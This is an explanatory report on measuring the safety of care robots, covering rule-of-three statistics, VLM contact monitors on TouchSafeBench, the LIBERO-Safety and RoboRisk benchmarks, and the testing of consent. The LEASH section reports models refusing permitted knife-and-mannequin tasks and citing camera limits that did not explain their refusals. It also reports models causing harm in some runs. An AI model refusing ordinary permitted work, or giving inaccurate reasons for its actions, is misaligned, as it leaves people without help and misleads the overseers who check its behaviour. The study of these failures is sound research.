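For 300 wipes, the upper bound on how often the robot skips the question is 1%. A resident whose face is wiped after every meal has about 1,100 wipes a year, so the robot could still skip the question up to about 11 times.

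The table applies the rule to a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day, the figure that Rachman and colleagues use.

| Movements tested without a failure | Time this takes | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 43 minutes | 1% | 100 a day |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 0.03% | 3 a day |
| 1 million | 100 days | 0.0003% | 11 a year |
| 11 million | 3 years | 0.00003% | 1 a year |

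To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in a given period on average, the developer has to run it for three times that period without a failure. If the robot fails once during the test, the required length rises to about 4.7 times the period.

A fleet of 1,000 robots could make 11 million movements in just over a day, but the rule also requires the trials to be independent. Robots that run the same model share its faults, so testing a thousand of them in identical rooms may reveal little more than testing one. Repeated trials with the same person may not be independent either. Suppose a robot wipes each of 20 residents 500 times without a failure. If failures occur at random, the 10,000 wipes indicate a failure rate below 0.03%. But if the robot fails with certain people, for example because it can't understand slurred speech, the developer has tested only 20 independent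 cases, and the robot could fail with as many as 14% of residents.

The developer must also count every trial. Koetsier (2026) points out in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that a polished demonstration shows only what a robot can do in ideal conditions. A company that films 20 attempts and publishes the best one gives no evidence about the failure rate.

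### Model updates and new homes

The rule of three predicts future failures only if future trials resemble past ones, which can no longer be assumed after a model update. An update meant to improve how the robot folds towels may also change how often it asks before a wipe, and trials from before the update can't show whether it did. Strictly speaking, the number of trials, n, returns to zero with each update. The developer can rerun a standard set of tests after each one, which will catch some new faults but not those that appear only in situations the tests don't cover.

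Moving the robot to a new home has a similar effect. The lighting may be dimmer, or the robot may ask its question and mistake an actor's "yes" on television for the resident's answer. Ten thousand successful wipes in the old home are then weak evidence about the first wipe in the new one.

*ARC*, a certification proposal from the company Wybe Labs, would not count evidence from a care home towards approval for private households, and it would give less autonomy to robots that keep learning on site. A robot would need at least 400 supervised hours on one task at one site, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, before it could work more independently on tasks near people that don't involve touching them.

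The test is too short to show that a robot meets that threshold. It allows one intervention in 400 hours, or 0.25 per 100 hours, but even a robot that needed none during the test could plausibly have a true rate of up to 3/400, or 0.75 per 100 hours. Showing that the true rate is below 0.25 per 100 hours takes 1,200 hours without an intervention. *ARC* describes its numbers as proposals that nobody has yet validated. For physical assistance, it would require live human supervision however good the robot's record is, which would use up much of the time a care home hopes to save.

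### Whether a model can tell that the robot is touching someone

People can't watch millions of movements to count failures, so developers would like a VLM to do it. The VLM would have to recognise when the robot touches someone. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested this ability with a benchmark called TouchSafeBench.

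Researchers simulated 2,940 episodes in which a four-legged robot with an arm shares a home with a person. In half of them, the robot follows the person around. In the rest, the robot and the person move objects in the same room. The simulator records every contact, so the correct answers don't depend on anyone's judgement.

Wang and colleagues used these episodes to build two tasks of 450 clips each. Each clip shows three moments. In one task, the VLM must classify the robot as safe, touching its surroundings or touching the person. In the other, it must warn of a collision with the surroundings up to a second ahead, or with the person 0.17 to 0.67 seconds ahead. Some clips are near misses, in which the robot comes within 1.5 metres of the person without touching anything, and the right answer is that there is no danger.

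The main score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three possible answers. The table shows the results with ordinary colour images from all four cameras.

| | Macro-F1, current contact | Macro-F1, early warning | False alarms in near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.2% | 47.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.2% | 48.9% | 70.0% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 46.3% | 40.8% | 34.0% |
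| Human expert | 74.1% | 75.3% | 22.2% |

The best score by any model on either task was 56.2%. Adding depth images, which show how far away things are, did not reliably improve scores. The best early warning score with any type of image was 51.2%.

On average across models and image types, the VLMs recognised contact in only 39% of the clips where the robot was touching the person and 21% of those where it was touching a wall or furniture. They often detected the wall but didn't connect it to the robot's body. When the robot was about to hit furniture, about half of their errors were warnings about the person instead.

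The false alarms would make these monitors disruptive. If a robot passes close to people 200 times a day, a monitor with GPT-5.5's false alarm rate would stop it unnecessarily about 150 times. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 raised fewer false alarms, but mainly because it gave fewer warnings overall. When it was given only an overhead map of the room, its false alarm rate fell to 6%, but its F1 score for warning of collisions with the surroundings also fell, to 8.5%.

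The human score comes from one expert. When the expert was limited to the cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head, their macro-F1 for current contact fell to 58%, partly because light contact leaves no visible trace. A camera may therefore be the wrong sensor for checking a gentle touch, however good the model is.

Simulated images don't seem to explain the poor results. On recordings of a real robot among walking people, GPT-5.5 distinguished safe moments from near-collisions 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also raised false alarms in 10 of 12 near misses. Newer models such as Gemini Robotics ER 2 may do better.

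TouchSafeBench counts every contact with a person as a collision, so even a perfect score would not qualify a model to monitor a robot wiping a resident's face. The model would sound the alarm each time the cloth touched the resident's chin.

### What counts as a failure

A robot's success rate also depends on what the tester counts as success. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained eight vision-language-action models on collision-free simulated demonstrations and tested them on several groups of tasks. In the human-interaction group, a robot arm must work safely with a simulated person. An attempt ends if the robot breaks any safety rule, and it succeeds only if the robot finishes the task without breaking one.

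Each result below covers 150 attempts, with ten tries at each of five tasks by three separately trained copies of the VLA.

| VLA | Standard conditions | Person's position varies | Reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 84.7% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 74.7% | 85.3% | 73.3% |
| VLA-JEPA | 81.3% | 83.3% | 59.3% |
| OpenVLA | 4.0% | 22.0% | 0.7% |

Rewording the instructions affected some models much more than others. VLA-JEPA did almost as well as π0.5 in standard conditions, but fell 24 points behind when the wording changed. Residents won't all ask for a wipe in the words the developer used in training, so a test with one fixed sentence would overstate how well a model like VLA-JEPA works.

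These success rates don't show how often the robot hit someone. Cui and colleagues report collision rates for a related group of tasks, in which the arm has to avoid a human hand holding an object. At the hardest level, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of attempts and collided in 10.0%, so most failures were not collisions. Models often froze, wandered or ran out of time, which is inconvenient but doesn't injure anyone. Checking compliance with a contact norm requires the collision rate, though a prospective buyer would also need the success rate.

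Cui and colleagues acknowledge that simulation can't fully capture real contact, hardware delays or unpredictable people. The number of attempts is also small for a safety claim, since even 150 attempts without a collision would establish only that the collision rate is below 2%.

RoboRisk, a benchmark that *LEASH* introduced in November 2026, counts harm separately from failure. It has 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks, in which general models control a robot arm directly. Human reviewers label each run as harmful, safe and successful, or safe but incomplete. "Harmful" includes situations that would probably cause damage if nobody intervened, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. The table shows how often six models caused harm without a safeguard.

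| Model | Simulation (276 runs) | Physical robot (13 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 15.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 15.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 23.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | Not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 76.9% |

The lowest rate, 9%, comes from simulation and the highest, 77%, from a physical robot, so the two aren't directly comparable. The researchers left GPT-6 Luna out of the physical tests because it had moved the arm unpredictably in preliminary trials. Each physical task had only one run per model, so one more harmful run would raise a model's rate by almost 8 percentage points. The simulated runs are three repeats of 92 tasks, which are variations on 19 scenarios, so they amount to fewer than 276 independent trials. RoboRisk also used tasks selected for their hazards, so a robot doing ordinary chores should cause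 harm less often.

With the LEASH safeguard, four models caused no harm in their 13 physical runs, but their true harm rates on such tasks could be as high as 21%.

### Models that stop working near people

A robot can also avoid harm by doing nothing. One of RoboRisk's physical tasks required the robot to move a cleaver around a person's hand, and another required it to put a small knife down next to a hand. The knives were silicone and the person was a mannequin. Without the safeguard, four of the five models refused both tasks and never moved the arm. The fifth, Grok 4.7, attempted both, and reviewers labelled both runs harmful.

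The two GPT models had behaved quite differently in simulation. On similar tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed the task safely in 30 of 36 runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 25. Gemini 4 Argon did this in only 8, so it was already cautious there.

When asked why they had declined, the models cited limits such as camera accuracy and calibration errors. But when the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the same models started work at once, with the same cameras and calibration. *LEASH* suggests that built-in safety rules may make the models too cautious when a person seems to be present. The models' explanations were therefore poor evidence of what had stopped them, so a robot's stated reasons may be an unreliable way to check compliance.

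The finding comes from eight physical runs, all with knives, so it doesn't show how these models would behave with a damp cloth. But it's a reason not to rely on simulation. A robot that has wiped 10,000 simulated chins might refuse to wipe the first real one. Its harm rate would then be zero, even though it had left the resident's face dirty.

### Asking the people the robot touches

Whether people find a robot's behaviour acceptable is a question for those people, and researchers have several ways of asking it.

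| Measure | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance | How close the robot can come before the person is uncomfortable | How she feels about the touch itself |
| Ratings after a touch | How comfortable, necessary or intrusive it seemed | Discomfort she has forgotten or is too polite to mention |
| Choice between two versions | Which one she prefers | Whether she wants either |
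| Skin conductance or pupil size | Arousal during the approach or touch | Whether the arousal is pleasant |

Researchers can also use standard questionnaires. In one called Godspeed, people rate how anxious or relaxed and how agitated or calm they feel. The Robotic Social Attributes Scale has items about discomfort. Using the same questions in different studies makes results easier to compare, but neither questionnaire includes a question about whether the robot had permission.

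Developers should report how many people objected to a touch, and how strongly, because an average rating is not enough to show that the touch is acceptable. When the robot Cody told people it was touching them to comfort them, 10 of 28 would have preferred no touch, and a middling average could hide a minority of that size.

The rule of three applies here as well. If 12 volunteers try a robot and nobody objects, up to 22% of similar people might still object. Care-home residents usually differ from the volunteers in the touch experiments, most of whom were young and healthy and had agreed to spend time with a robot.

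Researchers also lack shared definitions of the behaviour they are testing. In HRI4Humanoids' survey *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*, a working group asks experts to help it develop standard terms and technical specifications for seven kinds of social behaviour: distance, touch, gaze, pointing, body movement, sound and timing.

A face wipe involves nearly all of these, since the robot approaches, looks at the resident, speaks, raises its arm and waits. With agreed terms, two laboratories could at least confirm that they had tested the same approach. The work seems to be at an early stage, since the survey's first question is whether experts agree with ISO's definition of a humanoid. The survey also describes touch as a form of nonverbal communication, which fits a comforting pat better than a face wipe.

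### Whether any test covers consent or culture

None of the benchmarks above tests whether the person agreed to be touched. TouchSafeBench treats all contact with a person as a collision, LIBERO-Safety tests whether movements are safe, and RoboRisk tests for harm. A robot could do well on all three and still wipe a resident who had refused.

Certification has the same gap. *ARC* notes that current ISO robot standards deal with physical safety and don't test whether a robot recognises the limits of its authority, and that related projects at IEEE, another standards body, don't yet certify robots in use. *ARC* proposes a test of whether robots recognise those limits. In one scenario, a resident asks for her insulin, and the robot should decline politely and call a nurse. This comes close to a consent test, but it concerns what the robot may do for someone who wants help, and consent also covers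 people who don't want it.

Research has a similar imbalance. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety and found that most were about physical safety, while fewer dealt with standards or with social and ethical questions. However, according to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 is the first to recognise psychological factors, such as operators' stress, as a remaining risk.

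A simple consent test for the face wipe could use actors to play residents who say yes, say no, fall asleep, or turn away halfway through. Another actor, playing a resident's son, could tell the robot to carry on regardless. Testers would count how often the robot touched someone without permission and how often it failed to help someone who had agreed. They could also time how long it took to move the cloth 30 centimetres away after a refusal. If the robot made no unwanted touch in 300 varied refusals, the rule of three would put its rate of unwanted touch below about 1%, with 95% confidence, for refusals like these.

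Actors tend to refuse more clearly than a tired resident or one with dementia. Testers could make the scenes more realistic by basing them on how residents refuse a nurse's help. They would still have to test the robot with real residents, while a nurse stands beside the resident, ready to stop it.

Existing tests of culture, such as *NormViz*, mostly cover what a model knows about customs, not how a robot moves or touches people. The consent test could fill part of this gap if the actors also refused in ways common in different cultures, such as "Don't trouble yourself". But this would take many more trials. If testers divided the 300 refusals among ten cultural groups, each group would have only 30, and a robot that respected all 30 could still be ignoring almost one in ten refusals from that group.
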